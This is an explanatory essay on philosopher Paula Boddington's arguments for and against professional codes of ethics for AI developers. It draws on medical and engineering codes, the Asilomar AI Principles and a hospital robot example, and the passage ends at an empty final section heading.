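# Paula Boddington's case for professional codes of ethics in AI

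## Boddington's project and the older codes it draws on

Paula Boddington is a British moral philosopher who has studied what a professional code of ethics could do for people who develop artificial intelligence. Such a code is a written statement of the duties that members of a profession accept because they belong to it. Doctors and civil engineers have worked under these codes for generations, but AI research developed largely without one. Boddington thinks a code for AI could be useful, but she has strong reservations and has never drafted one. Most of her reservations come from the record of older codes, especially in medicine.

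### The project and its publications

Before she worked on AI, Boddington studied ethical questions in medicine, genetics and genomics, often in teams with sociologists, lawyers and laboratory scientists. She has degrees in philosophy, psychology and law, according to the author note on The Portobello Bookshop's *Paula Boddington* page. She moved into AI through a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on the risks of powerful technologies. In 2015 the institute ran a funding round for "beneficial AI" with money from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. One grant went to Michael Wooldridge, the head of Oxford's computer science department, for a project called "Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge*, gives the recommended amount as $125,000. Boddington did her research in Wooldridge's department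 with him and the Oxford philosopher Peter Millican.

Boddington (2016), in *The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes*, said the project's purpose was to analyse what codes of ethics are for and what makes them hard to produce, "not to produce a code of ethics as such", although the project's name suggests otherwise. The funder described the work more boldly a year later, when Davey (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, said she was laying the groundwork for a code. Instead of rules, Boddington offers questions to ask of any proposed code and a good deal of evidence about how earlier ones went.

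Her main writings on the subject are these:

- The 2016 paper, which she gave at a workshop in New York that July, picks out seven areas where AI raises distinctive or especially acute ethical problems.
- *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a short book of eight chapters, is the fullest statement of her argument. It runs from a primer on ethics, through the history and failings of professional codes, to suggestions for how to go about writing one.
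- *Normative modes* (2020), her chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, covers both codes and technical standards, and argues that codes rest on wider social values which their texts may leave out.
- *AI Ethics* (2023) is a textbook. It grew out of her teaching on a master's course, as she explains on Five Books' *Books by Paula Boddington* page, and includes different views of what intelligence is and why people value it.

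Since then she has written less about codes and more about what it is to be a person. In *Personhood as projection* (2023), Boddington, Northcott and Featherstone examined the dehumanisation of people living with dementia. She connected this work to AI in a March 2025 conference paper, *Artificial intelligence, the limits of human cognition, and the poverty of ‘rationality’*, arguing that the idea of rationality behind AI, which stresses reaching goals efficiently, can directly conflict with what good care requires. In 2026 she returned to the older theme with a chapter on what AI ethics can learn from medical ethics, bioethics and animal ethics, published in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli).

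Her current post is uncertain. Her most recent post on record is Associate Professor of Philosophy and Healthcare at the University of West London. But the contributor note in the 2026 volume lists only past posts, at Bristol, the Australian National University, Cardiff and Oxford. The *Team profiles* page for the University of West London's ageing institute also did not include her in September 2025.

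### Professional codes and their neighbours

Several other kinds of rules are related to professional codes. Law binds everyone in a jurisdiction, and the state enforces it. Safety and technical standards usually come from industry or government bodies and cover how a product must perform. Research ethics rules come from the institutions that fund, host or oversee research, and they apply to the research project. A funding council can make compliance a condition of funding, according to the University of Oxford web page for Boddington's project. Prominent scientists also issue statements on their own authority. Boddington's example is the principles from the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.

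A professional code is distinctive because its duties come with membership. A doctor who moves to another hospital keeps the same duties, and the body that admitted the doctor can also discipline or expel them. In professions where only members may practise, expulsion ends a career. Even where the penalties are weaker, a respected professional body has some influence over people who value their standing in it. But membership alone does not turn rules into ethics, as the University of Oxford's *What is ethics anyway* page points out with the example of a private club that has a code of conduct for its members.

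Boddington wants these instruments to work together, since each has gaps that another can fill. Law often lacks the nuance that a rich account of ethics needs, but it has to spell out its concepts because judges have to decide particular cases. She therefore recommends looking to case law when an abstract ethical term needs more detail. She is more ambivalent about statements by eminent scientists. The people at a meeting like Asilomar know the subject better than anyone, but other people will live with the results and may have quite different interests. It is also often unclear who chose the participants, or whether they chose themselves.

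Any of these codes can also be aspirational or operational. An aspirational code states ideals without saying who must do what, while an operational code is specific enough for an engineer to turn into concrete steps. "Respect users' privacy" is aspirational, because an engineer who accepts it still has to decide which data to log and when to delete them. Boddington sees a use for both kinds, but thinks engineers at the front line of AI development particularly need operational codes. She has little patience with ideals that commit nobody to anything. Her example in the 2016 paper is the declaration that AI should benefit the whole of humankind, which she calls "virtue signalling", meaning displaying good values in order to be seen to have them.

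Specific rules have drawbacks too, as an example in the same paper shows. IIIM, an AI research institute in Iceland, refuses military funding and collaborates with civilian researchers only if no more than 15% of their funding over the past five years came from military sources. This rule is easy to apply, since anyone with the accounts can check it. But it shuts out researchers who could not find other money, however peaceful their work, and Boddington observes more generally that it is easier to be ethical the richer you are. She is concerned that a precise threshold burdens some people more than others, a problem that the drafters of a vague ideal never have to face. She takes no position on whether the institute is right to avoid military money.

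### Codes that follow catastrophe

Boddington argues that to understand a code, you have to know what prompted it. Medical codes are very often prompted by disasters. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German doctors for experiments on prisoners. Its 1947 judgment included ten principles for research on human beings, now known as the Nuremberg Code, the first of which makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and has revised it many times since.

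Boddington takes two things from Nuremberg. One concerns agreement across cultures. She thinks countries adopted the resulting codes so readily because the experiments were so vile that nobody could fail to see them as evil, and she offers this to anyone who doubts that an international code can rest on shared values. The other concerns the limits of codes as such. The court refused to accept "I was only following orders" as an excuse, and she concludes that "simply following a code, a set of instructions, is not a morality". That is an awkward lesson for someone making a case for codes, and she doesn't try to soften it. (Germany had in fact issued guidelines on medical experiments in 1931, before the atrocities.)

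Boddington's claim about ready adoption looks too generous given her own second example, the Tuskegee study. Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men in Alabama who had syphilis and left them untreated, even after penicillin became the standard cure. The study ended in 1972, after a newspaper exposed it, which was 25 years after an American tribunal wrote the Nuremberg Code. Countries may have agreed quickly on the Code's principles, but that did little for the men in Alabama. Boddington mentions Tuskegee only briefly, as one of many scandals that reshaped medical ethics. In the United States, it led to a 1974 law that put federally funded research on human subjects under the control of review boards.

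Scandals prompt new rules, but Boddington doubts that they produce good ones. She quotes the lawyers' saying that hard cases make bad law, and gives the example of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women in the late 1950s and early 1960s and that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. The reaction made it harder to do research on pregnant women. It also kept the drug from patients who had little or no chance of becoming pregnant, which was a loss because thalidomide turned out to help treat a painful complication of leprosy and a cancer of the bone marrow. These harms are easier to overlook than a child's missing limbs, because hardly anyone notices a patient who went without a useful drug or a pregnant woman whose doctor had no data to go on.

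Boddington concludes that nobody should wait for a catastrophe before developing codes of ethics for AI, especially if that catastrophe might threaten humanity's existence. She also warns that graphic and extreme examples attract attention and can skew the resulting policy, and that the way someone describes a case can determine what others learn from it.

### Codes that anticipate trouble

The alternative is to write the rules first. In 2011 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research, published the Principles of Robotics, a short set of general rules from a group that included the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Britain had recently been through a fierce public reaction against genetically modified crops. Drawing on Bryson's account of the meeting, Boddington writes that it explicitly aimed to spare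 robotics the same fate. (She has separate objections to the content of the principles, which describe robots simply as products.)

Principles written to avoid a backlash can still be right, but a text meant to reassure the public succeeds once the public feels reassured, whether or not anyone builds robots differently. Boddington worries that looking ethical may come to matter more than being ethical. She lists other possible motives for writing a code, including fear of lawsuits and the hope of attracting research funding, and wants readers to consider them when interpreting the text.

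Her book applies this kind of reading to a 2016 study for the European Parliament on civil law rules for robots. The study traced Western fear of robots to old tales such as the golem, a clay creature that escapes its maker's control. It contrasted this fear with a more relaxed attitude in the Far East, which it explained partly by Shinto belief, and raised the concern that Western fear might hold back the robotics industry. Boddington objects that the comparison credits the East with a metaphysics but the West only with "spooky stories". The study could as easily have cited Genesis, in which a creator makes autonomous beings who disobey him, and treated the fear as part of a serious tradition of thought. It also gave weight to warnings from well-known technologists and scientists while playing down similar worries among the public. This is a lot to draw from one passage of a policy document,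 but the passage is a fair example of how people writing a preamble can decide whose concerns count before they set out any rules.

### Codes that copy other codes

Writers of codes also borrow from other fields. Social scientists modelled their research ethics codes closely on medical ones, and Boddington thinks their field suffered from being "shoehorned into a medical model". The risks differ in kind and degree, since an interview can embarrass someone but not poison them as a drug could. The methods differ too. A signed consent form makes much less sense for a sociologist who spends months watching a hospital ward, where people come and go all day, than for a doctor giving an injection.

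Boddington also sees lost knowledge as a drawback of research regulation. Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which volunteers obeyed instructions to give what they thought were electric shocks, could hardly get approval today, and neither could Philip Zimbardo's 1971 prison experiment. Both distressed their subjects, but she thinks both taught us something valuable about how ordinary people come to do harm. Critics have since badly damaged the credibility of the prison study, so her argument depends mostly on Milgram's experiments. She advises working out what the various forms of AI need, rather than adjusting whatever code is at hand or assuming that one model will suit them all.

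That advice applies to Boddington too, since she leans on medicine more than on any other field. Millican, in his foreword to the book, calls medical ethics probably the closest relative of AI ethics. The philosopher Thomas Grote, whose chapter appears opposite hers in the 2026 volume, disagrees. Nyholm and colleagues summarise him as sceptical that bioethics can offer much guidance on method, because ethical problems in AI have a different structure. This objection would be serious for anyone who wanted to apply a medical code to AI. It is weaker against the 2017 book, which uses medicine mainly as a long record of what happens when people write codes, including the mistakes.

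### Enforcement from outside

One of her medical examples, the registration of drug trials, is more encouraging. Drug companies used to be able to run several trials of a product and publish only the favourable results, so doctors who read the journals overestimated the drug. Appeals to honesty had not solved this, and in 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had entered it in a public register before it began. If a company then withholds the result, other researchers can at least see that it is missing. The editors had no authority over the companies, but the companies wanted to publish in major journals because doing so helps sell a drug.

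Boddington says only that the episode "may show" the effectiveness of outside pressure, and her caution seems right. Registration is unusually easy to police, because an editor can compare two dates to see whether a trial was registered before its first patient enrolled, without the company's help. Most duties in a professional code, such as honesty with clients or staying within one's competence, are harder for an outsider to check.

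## Why Boddington thinks AI developers need a code

Outsiders find it hard to check whether a professional is competent or honest, and Boddington's argument for codes starts from that difficulty. Reduced to its steps, the argument in her 2017 book is this:

1. Professionals know things and can do things that their clients and the public cannot.
2. Clients and the public are therefore vulnerable, because they depend on work they are unable to judge.
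3. The work can do a great deal of good, but it can also do serious harm, including to people who never asked for it.
4. Professionals therefore owe special duties on top of the ones everybody has, and a code of ethics states them.

### From a gap in knowledge to a list of duties

Boddington describes the difference in knowledge and power between professionals and everyone else as a gradient of vulnerability, which leaves clients and the public exposed to the people they rely on. An important part of it is epistemic vulnerability, or exposure to harm from knowing too little. A patient may know things the doctor doesn't, such as when the pain started, but still be unable to tell whether the treatment suits the illness. Credentials add to the gradient because they give a profession prestige and keep out people who lack them, however much those people know.

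The usual contents of a code follow fairly directly from this gap. Clients can't test a professional's skill, so professionals promise to be competent and keep their knowledge up to date. Clients also can't tell where that skill ends, so professionals promise to stay within their expertise and take advice when they need it. They promise to disclose risks because clients would not otherwise see them. Their work can also harm people who have no dealings with them, for instance by damaging the environment, so codes usually add a duty to avoid harming the public.

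The third step rests on the assumption that the profession's work is worth having, which codes rarely defend. Few people need convincing that medicine is valuable, even though philosophers have trouble defining health. People agree much less about what counts as a benefit from AI, which makes it harder to write principles for it.

The weakest part of Boddington's argument is the step from saying that developers have duties to saying that they need a code. In *The ethical challenges of artificial intelligence*, a short magazine article, she says that codes are needed because professionals have knowledge "which could be used to the detriment of clients or the general public". But someone could agree and conclude that the public needs stricter laws, or developers of better character. She still has to show what a written statement of shared duties would add.

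### A doctor, a bridge engineer and an AI developer

The argument fits doctors most easily. A patient considering heart surgery can't judge the surgeon's technique and may not know that the operation carries a risk of stroke, so the surgeon has to be competent and has to mention that risk. A family doctor who suspects a heart problem should refer the patient to a cardiologist. Doctors also have a duty to the public, because prescribing antibiotics too freely helps resistant bacteria spread to other people.

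For a bridge engineer, the public matters more than the client. The client may be a highway agency whose own engineers can check the calculations, but the drivers who cross the bridge can't check them and never meet the engineer. According to a ruling by the NSPE, an American society of professional engineers, an engineer who sees a danger should first use every avenue of appeal inside the company. If that fails, the engineer should warn the employer and then take the matter to the client and the responsible authorities. The ruling interprets an older version of the society's code, and it puts rules about public safety above all others.

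The AI developer can be even further from the people at risk. Northpointe sold American courts software that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend. Davey recounts that journalists at ProPublica found it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both ways when the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. The courts were the clients, but the defendants had the most to lose, and neither could easily have discovered the problem unaided.

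In this case, competence would have meant measuring the errors for each group before selling the product. Honesty about risk would have meant telling judges which kinds of fairness the score did and did not provide. Staying within one's expertise would have meant asking lawyers and criminologists whether such a score belonged in sentencing. Developers may not fully understand their own systems, but Boddington told Davey that they can at least tell people "how much you know and how much you don't know".

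### What a code may do, and the Asilomar Principles

Boddington's remarks can be grouped into four functions that a code may serve, though she doesn't list them herself: guiding practitioners, expressing commitments they share, building trust, and clarifying who is responsible for what. *An Introduction to the Societal Roles of Ethics Codes*, by Laas, Davis and Hildt, gives six uses: setting special standards, teaching newcomers, reminding experienced members, settling disputes, telling outsiders what to expect, and justifying discipline or legal liability. Their list is more practical and more explicit about punishment, but it doesn't include expressing commitment.

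Boddington's comments on the Asilomar AI Principles show how hard it is for a text to do these things. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which also funded her project, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where the molecular biologists had met in 1975. Participants included prominent AI researchers, people from industry, and scholars in law, philosophy and economics. They agreed on 23 principles covering research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Boddington did not attend because the institute had invited the lead investigators on its grants, and she was not one. The principles are not a professional code, and the institute considers them aspirational, so in some of her criticisms she expects more of them than their drafters intended.

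Under Principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Boddington likes this ideal but doubts that it is always technically possible, and the principle gives developers no guidance for cases where it isn't. She would reword it to ask developers to make the causes of harm traceable as far as possible. Where that fails, she calls for steps to assign responsibility and redress. She also asks for full consideration of what counts as harm.

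Boddington takes this idea from strict liability, under which someone can owe compensation without being at fault. The comparison is imperfect, since the victim normally still has to prove what caused the harm, and an opaque system makes that difficult. The EU's 2024 product liability directive is closer to what she wants, because it lets a court presume a likely causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Her version is more realistic than the original, but an engineer would still struggle to turn it into concrete steps. "As far as possible" leaves developers to decide how hard to try, and the sentence leaves out who has to arrange the redress.

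In *What Are Codes of Ethics For?*, Lichtenberg (1996) gives a medical example of how much a code's wording can matter. The American Medical Association's code once condemned "sexual misconduct" without defining it, so a doctor could assume that his own behaviour didn't count. A later version said that any sexual contact during the doctor-patient relationship was misconduct. Lichtenberg thinks a code this specific can change behaviour even when people already know right from wrong, because it forces them to describe to themselves what they are doing.

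The Asilomar Principles look impressive as an expression of shared commitment. The institute's staff distilled a list from recent reports on AI and revised it with the participants, who debated it for several days and then voted. Only principles with 90% approval made the final list. Boddington worries that people can reach this level of agreement by choosing words abstract enough to hide what they disagree about. She would have liked to see the issues that divided the participants, perhaps in a minority report.

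Some of the principles support her view. Principle 11 asks for AI to be compatible with both human rights and cultural diversity, although some cultures reject some understandings of human rights. She suggests that programmers, who are used to finding bugs, might have noticed this conflict. Principle 18 says that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided, and she points out that letting the enemy win would avoid one. Principle 23 says that superintelligence should serve only "widely shared" ideals, but large minorities can widely share an ideal too, and a majority's ideals can do great damage to minorities.

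Engineers have had the same trouble. In 1947 all eight major American engineering organisations adopted or assented to a single code, but some kept their own codes for the details and came to rely on them, and the common code slowly lost influence. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), who tell this history in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, conclude that a short code is easier to approve because its generality hides disagreement, while a long one makes engineers less likely to discover the disagreement later, when it would do more harm. A 90% rule is still defensible, because a principle that a third of the profession rejects would be a poor basis for holding anyone to account. But a 90% vote is better evidence of commitment when the principle's wording rules something out.

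Trust is a problem because the public is left out. The research principles include exchange between scientists and policy makers, and cooperation among researchers and developers, but no role for the public. The public had no formal place at the conference either. Boddington estimates from the list of names that about 20% of the participants were women, and she could find no stated basis for choosing them. Anyone could add their name to the principles online, but only after the participants had settled the wording.

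This matters most for the word "benefit", which the principles use repeatedly. Boddington asks whether a private company might count it as a benefit if people came to depend on its products. Those people may well disagree, and her argument from vulnerability gives them a strong claim to be heard. She also warns that trust is not good in itself, since people who mean harm are often very good at winning it. She advises organisations to be precise about their own concerns and limits, which she thinks will earn more trust than bland statements of general values.

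Boddington objects to how two of the principles handle responsibility. Principle 9 gives the designers and builders of advanced AI a responsibility to shape the moral implications of its use and misuse. She thinks this could backfire if it holds people responsible for problems they have little or no control over. People resist responsibility when they expect it to lead to blame, and she cites research that links responsibility without control to stress at work and serious ill health. Principle 15 says the prosperity AI creates should benefit all of humanity, but it assigns this task to nobody. She suspects governments would have to deal with the lost jobs and the growing gaps in wealth.

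The first problem seems easier to fix. A code could limit developers' duties to what they control, such as testing for foreseeable misuse and warning customers about it. Sharing prosperity is a matter for taxation and public spending, and no engineer can do it as part of the job. Boddington herself says a professional code may be the wrong place for questions that aren't the direct responsibility of individual members.

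### Davis on the pressure to cut corners

Even a precise code has to give people a reason to follow it when they would lose something by doing so. Michael Davis, an American philosopher who works on engineering ethics, finds such a reason in engineers' own position. He and Luegenbiehl use the Challenger disaster to explain it. On the night before the space shuttle's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, unanimously advised against it. They feared that the rubber seals between the booster segments would fail in near-freezing weather. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them. NASA wanted to launch, and Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

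Luegenbiehl and Davis imagine engineering without a code. An engineer could still refuse to do something dangerous, but only as a matter of personal conscience. The employer could treat those qualms as a defect, like a tendency to make errors, and hire someone more agreeable. If putting safety first is part of being an engineer, the employer can expect the replacement to refuse too. Davis therefore sees a code as a contract between professionals. It protects each of them from pressure to cut corners by making it likely that most others will also resist.

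Lichtenberg makes the same point more generally. When many people follow a rule, each of them sacrifices less and each contribution achieves more. If only one firm gives up a kind of advertising, it loses business to its rivals, but if they all give it up, none is put at a disadvantage.

Nobody signs this contract. Davis writes in an encyclopedia entry that someone who objects that they never promised to follow the code will be told, "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer." The obligation rests on fairness, since anyone who practises as an engineer benefits from other engineers' restraint. Davis also rejects the view that a code is what a profession owes society in return for high incomes and prestige. That view can't explain why early engineering codes devoted so much space to how engineers should treat one another, a subject the public hardly cared about.

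Davis starts from the pressure on professionals and Boddington from the exposure of everyone else, but their arguments fit together well. Boddington explains what the duties should be, and Davis adds the step her argument lacks by explaining why professionals need to accept those duties jointly and in a form they can point to. They also take a similar view of whom the duties protect. It was unclear whether the "public" in engineering codes included the astronauts, who worked for Thiokol's client. In *Thinking Like an Engineer*, an essay that first appeared in 1991, Davis (2009) takes the public to be those whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time leaves them vulnerable to an engineer's power, which is very nearly Boddington's gradient.

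The contract works only if most people keep it, and Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that a code nobody follows gives Lund no professional reason to refuse. AI is far from that level of compliance. The philosopher Rob Reich argues on the Stanford HAI website that company codes achieve little unless they become norms for all responsible researchers, because the bad practices happen elsewhere. Principle 5 of the Asilomar list addresses this problem by calling on teams to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Boddington finds the research principles hard to disagree with, but would like them to acknowledge who would lose by following them and what they would lose. For example, a company that slows down to test its system still has to answer to its shareholders.

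### Ladd's objection

The American philosopher John Ladd thought the idea of a professional code of ethics was confused. As Lichtenberg presents his argument, ethics presumes that people are autonomous, meaning they work out for themselves what is right. A professional body that imposes principles on its members may be making rules, but it isn't doing ethics. A committee can't settle an ethical question by issuing a document, just as it can't settle a question in physics that way.

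Lichtenberg replies that the word matters little, and that Ladd's opponents could speak of a "code of conduct" instead. Laws against murder also restrict autonomy, and few people object to them. She thinks we usually care more about what people do than about the purity of their motives. A code gives professionals a strong reason to act, but other reasons can override it, so it doesn't require blind obedience. Someone who rejects an important rule can say so publicly and refuse to follow it. Critics also say that good people don't need a code and bad people will ignore it, but she replies that most people are somewhere in between and can be influenced by their colleagues' disapproval.

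Boddington could accept most of this, but her view is closer to Ladd's than Lichtenberg's is. She concludes from Nuremberg that following a code does not amount to a morality. She also thinks putting ethics into a code can be dangerous if people come to see ethics as a separate part of life, or the code as something imposed by an outside authority. In response, she proposes procedures for criticising and revising the code, and suggests phrasing some of the Asilomar Principles as questions. Such a code would leave ethical questions open, as Ladd wants, but give less guidance.

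Her argument from vulnerability is a better answer. A defendant facing a faulty risk score needs the developer to have tested it, whatever the developer's motives, and can't wait for the profession to finish reflecting on ethics. Relying on good character instead would not help much. The Association of Internet Researchers has recommended *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, as a guide where rules don't give an answer. Boddington points out that Aristotle thought few people had it, and that they acquired it over years in a stable culture. A fast-moving technology makes that difficult. So Ladd may be right that a code can't settle what is ethical, but people who depend on professionals still have good reason to want one.

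### Whose interests a code serves

Boddington also takes seriously the objection that professions write codes for their own benefit. She cites the social scientists Martyn Hammersley, who says that a code may promote a group's financial and professional interests, and Robert Dingwall, who makes a similar point about ethical regulation as a whole. Codes often include a rule against bringing the profession into disrepute, and merely having a body that issues a code helps raise a profession's status. The gap in knowledge between professionals and the public makes this worse, because the public may be unable to tell whether a rule protects them or the profession.

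The early history of engineering codes supports the charge. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a code in 1912 that made protecting the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first professional obligation. Its duties to the public were mostly to educate people and correct exaggerated claims. Other early codes barred engineers from taking over one another's work, which helped those already hired but may have harmed their clients.

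Boddington could reply that a rule can serve a profession and the public at once. Davis's whole argument depends on this, since a code that lets an engineer safely refuse to cut corners benefits both the engineer and the people who would have been hurt. The charge of self-interest therefore damages some clauses more than others, and a reader can ask who would lose if each clause were removed. She could also reply that self-interest is a reason to change who writes the code. Laas and colleagues note that a code written only by professionals will probably differ from one written by legislators or ethicists, and that some codes address only their members' own concerns. Boddington wants lawyers, economists, social scientists and members of the public involved, along with people who have serious interests outside AI.

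Professions can also correct themselves, though slowly. Critics attacked the early engineering codes almost as soon as they appeared for focusing too much on employers and fellow engineers. By 1977, 65 years after the electrical engineers had put employers first, one code required engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. Most of the major American engineering societies later adopted at least part of it.

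## Where AI departs from medicine and engineering

American engineering societies were slow to put the public first, but they could rewrite their rules and hold their members to them. Boddington thinks AI mostly lacks such societies. An ordinary code rests on the assumptions that it is clear who belongs to the profession, that a professional body can discipline its members, and that they understand and control what they make. She thinks these assumptions all hold less well in AI, and she pays most attention to control.

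### Open membership and concentrated resources

Unlike a doctor, an AI developer needs no licence, and someone expelled by a professional body can keep working. Many developers belong to bodies such as the IEEE, an engineering association that had over 400,000 members when Boddington wrote her 2017 book, but nobody has to join. She imagines a self-taught programmer building something powerful alone in their mother's basement, and suspects that a reckless one who wants to save the world could be worse than a malicious one.

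Open membership also makes it hard to find out what developers agree on. A professional body can consult its members and hold a vote, but nobody has a list of everyone who works on AI. Developers' aims conflict too, since some want the field to slow down while others are trying to build superhuman machines as soon as they can. AI has so many uses that Boddington expects any general code to be very broad, with more detailed codes for particular applications.

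A few companies and individuals control huge amounts of money, computing power and personal data. Boddington cites a 2017 letter by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, who warned that companies were capturing personal information and that campaigns were using it to target political advertising. This concentration of control makes it harder to write a good code of ethics, because the public debate she wants would take place partly on platforms whose owners use AI to decide what people see.

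A professional body may never hear of a programmer who works alone, while a giant company is easy to find but may be too powerful to discipline.

### Developers who don't understand their own systems

Clients and the public are normally at the exposed end of the gradient of vulnerability, but Boddington's most distinctive claim is that AI developers are vulnerable too. She told Davey that codes in medicine and engineering assume professionals have adequate control over their work. A structural engineer can't excuse a collapsed building by saying nobody knew it would fall, because engineers are supposed to calculate that.

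Developers of machine-learning systems don't write most of a system's rules. They set up a training process that adjusts a very large number of internal values until the system does well on examples. The result may work without anyone knowing why. Its developers can struggle to predict what it will do in a new situation, to explain what it did, and to justify that to the people affected. Justification matters most to Boddington, who thinks of ethics as largely about how we justify ourselves to others.

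One objection is that doctors also prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. Boddington replies that medicine compensates with a robust system of safety checks, and that medical knowledge steadily grows. AI needs similar checks, but some of its decisions may be impossible to explain even in principle.

That last claim is stronger than her argument needs. She accepts that experts disagree about how transparent AI systems can become, and in medicine people can safely use a product they don't understand if they test it well. A system that its developers can neither explain nor test reliably is more worrying. A drug is still the same chemical after its trial, but, as Davey notes, a learning system can change its behaviour in response to its environment.

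Specialisation adds to the vulnerability that opaque systems create, because each developer may understand only a small part of a large project. Boddington also retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. The story suggests that a fully trained sorcerer would have managed better, which she thinks might be optimistic for some kinds of AI. She thinks the fear of losing control is probably greater for AI than for any other technology, though it isn't unique to AI, since people have also worried about organisms escaping from biotechnology labs.

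### Why outsiders need a larger say

Boddington concludes that the companies with the most money and data are gaining power over everyone else, while their developers understand the systems behind that power less and less. A surgeon also has a lot of power over a patient, but the surgeon's knowledge is a good reason to accept it. AI developers can offer less of this reassurance. This also weakens the authority of a code of ethics, because a professional body relies on people's respect for its members' expertise.

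She therefore wants outsiders to have a larger say than they have in other fields. If developers are still working out how to control their machines, the people who will live with the results should at least be kept informed, and ideally take part. Another reason is that attempts to build ethical behaviour into machines raise questions about choice and responsibility that computer scientists have no special training to answer, and she considers this work too important to leave to AI professionals. The University of Oxford page on her project's response to the Principles of Robotics also calls for dialogue among everyone affected.

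This argument supports giving the public a say in which risks are acceptable and what the systems are for, but not handing them technical decisions, because they usually know even less than developers about how a model works. Boddington told Davey that citizen groups have already helped in medicine by keeping a close eye on the field, as have "maverick" doctors who question what medicine is ultimately for.

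In *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code*, Boddington recommends that statements of principle stress the values AI is most likely to threaten and explain why. For example, because some AI systems are opaque, there is reason to insist on transparency and on records that others can audit. She also warns against treating regulation as an end in itself, because badly judged restrictions could hamper people trying to stop malicious uses of AI.

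### Machine behaviour

Professional codes usually cover how professionals behave and how their products affect other people. Boddington says a code for AI must also cover how the machine itself behaves. In the 2016 paper, she says this applies to any machine that can act in ways its designer didn't foresee, whether or not it is genuinely intelligent.

AI may need a separate category from other engineered products because its possible failures are harder to list. Engineers can list most of the ways in which a car's brakes fail. When brakes do fail, the manufacturer is responsible for a faulty product, and nobody writes a code of conduct for brakes. But someone who asks an AI agent to finish a task may not be able to list the steps it could take, some of which might be harmful even if the task gets done. Its developers therefore have to decide in advance what kinds of action are off limits,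 how they will test for them and who will intervene.

Boddington warns that very general discussions of machine autonomy tend to become vague. She recommends working through the problem in a particular setting, and chooses a hospital ward.

### A robot on a hospital ward

Responsibility on a hospital ward is partly written down and partly based on habits that staff have worked out among themselves. Two people may check the same thing, or duties may be split between people who rarely speak. A robot that takes over someone's work will therefore displace some responsibilities, even if nobody thinks of the robot as responsible for anything.

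Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, gives the example of a machine that helps elderly patients to drink. Dehydration is common in hospitals and can make people confused. But even if the machine works perfectly and never spills, scalds anyone or gives them too much, patients who drink more may fall on their way to the toilet. They may also wet the bed more often, and staff may respond by fitting catheters. Some of these patients could then become incontinent, usually permanently, and need specialist accommodation when they leave. While they wait for it, they may have to stay in hospital beds that other patients need.

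Before the machine arrived, a care assistant might have held the cup. The assistant might also have noticed how much a patient was drinking, offered help with getting to the toilet, and told a nurse if the patient seemed confused. The task description given to the designers may not mention this other work. Once the machine takes over the drinks, someone else has to do the rest, and perhaps nobody will realise that they should.

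Boddington saw how easily hospital staff can overlook this kind of knowledge when she worked as a nursing auxiliary in London. A patient on tuberculosis drugs kept complaining of nausea, and the nurses thought the patient was exaggerating. Boddington had taken tuberculosis drugs herself and knew how sick they could make people, but as the lowest-ranking person on the ward she struggled to get anyone to listen. A designer who asks only senior staff what an auxiliary does could miss much of what auxiliaries know.

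Automation can also change how people see mistakes. Staff might once have blamed a colleague for carelessness, but with a robot they may see the same failure as trouble operating the equipment. This could be fairer to staff, or it could mean that nobody is held responsible when a patient is neglected.

For this reason, Boddington says the *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) fall "badly short". Rule 2 makes humans, "not robots", the responsible agents. Rule 3 classes robots as products, which should be safe and secure like any other. Under Rule 5, people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, and the drafters suggest a register like the one for cars.

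The drinks machine could satisfy all three rules and still leave patients worse off. It is a safe product, and the hospital would presumably be its registered owner. An injured patient could use the register to decide whom to sue, but it wouldn't show that the falls began when the machine arrived. Boddington wants designers and users to test robots in the places where people will use them, and to agree on where the designer's responsibility ends and the user's begins. She thinks naming a single responsible person may be unrealistic.

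The drafters have a reasonable defence. Boden and colleagues explicitly allow designers and users to share liability, so the register is only a starting point. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics at the drafting meeting were most worried about how eagerly people identify with machines. Companies and governments could exploit this by making robots the responsible party. In the published version of her defence, Bryson adds that the principles were meant partly as design specifications for robots that could enter British society as legal products, and never for every conceivable robot.

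Boddington's and Bryson's positions are more compatible than Boddington's "badly short" suggests. Boddington doesn't ask the law to blame robots, and she thinks that studying the whole system may let a hospital avoid the question of whether a robot could be responsible. The National Health Service mainly wants to know how errors happen so it can correct them. Bryson's rule stops a company from blaming its machine, but a hospital still has to work out which human duties the machine has disturbed.

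Boddington also wants "safety" to include protecting moral and social norms. This seems less helpful, because the word could then cover almost any objection to a robot. Her drinking example doesn't need the broader definition, since falls and incontinence are physical harms.

### Mittelstadt and Reich on the comparison with medicine

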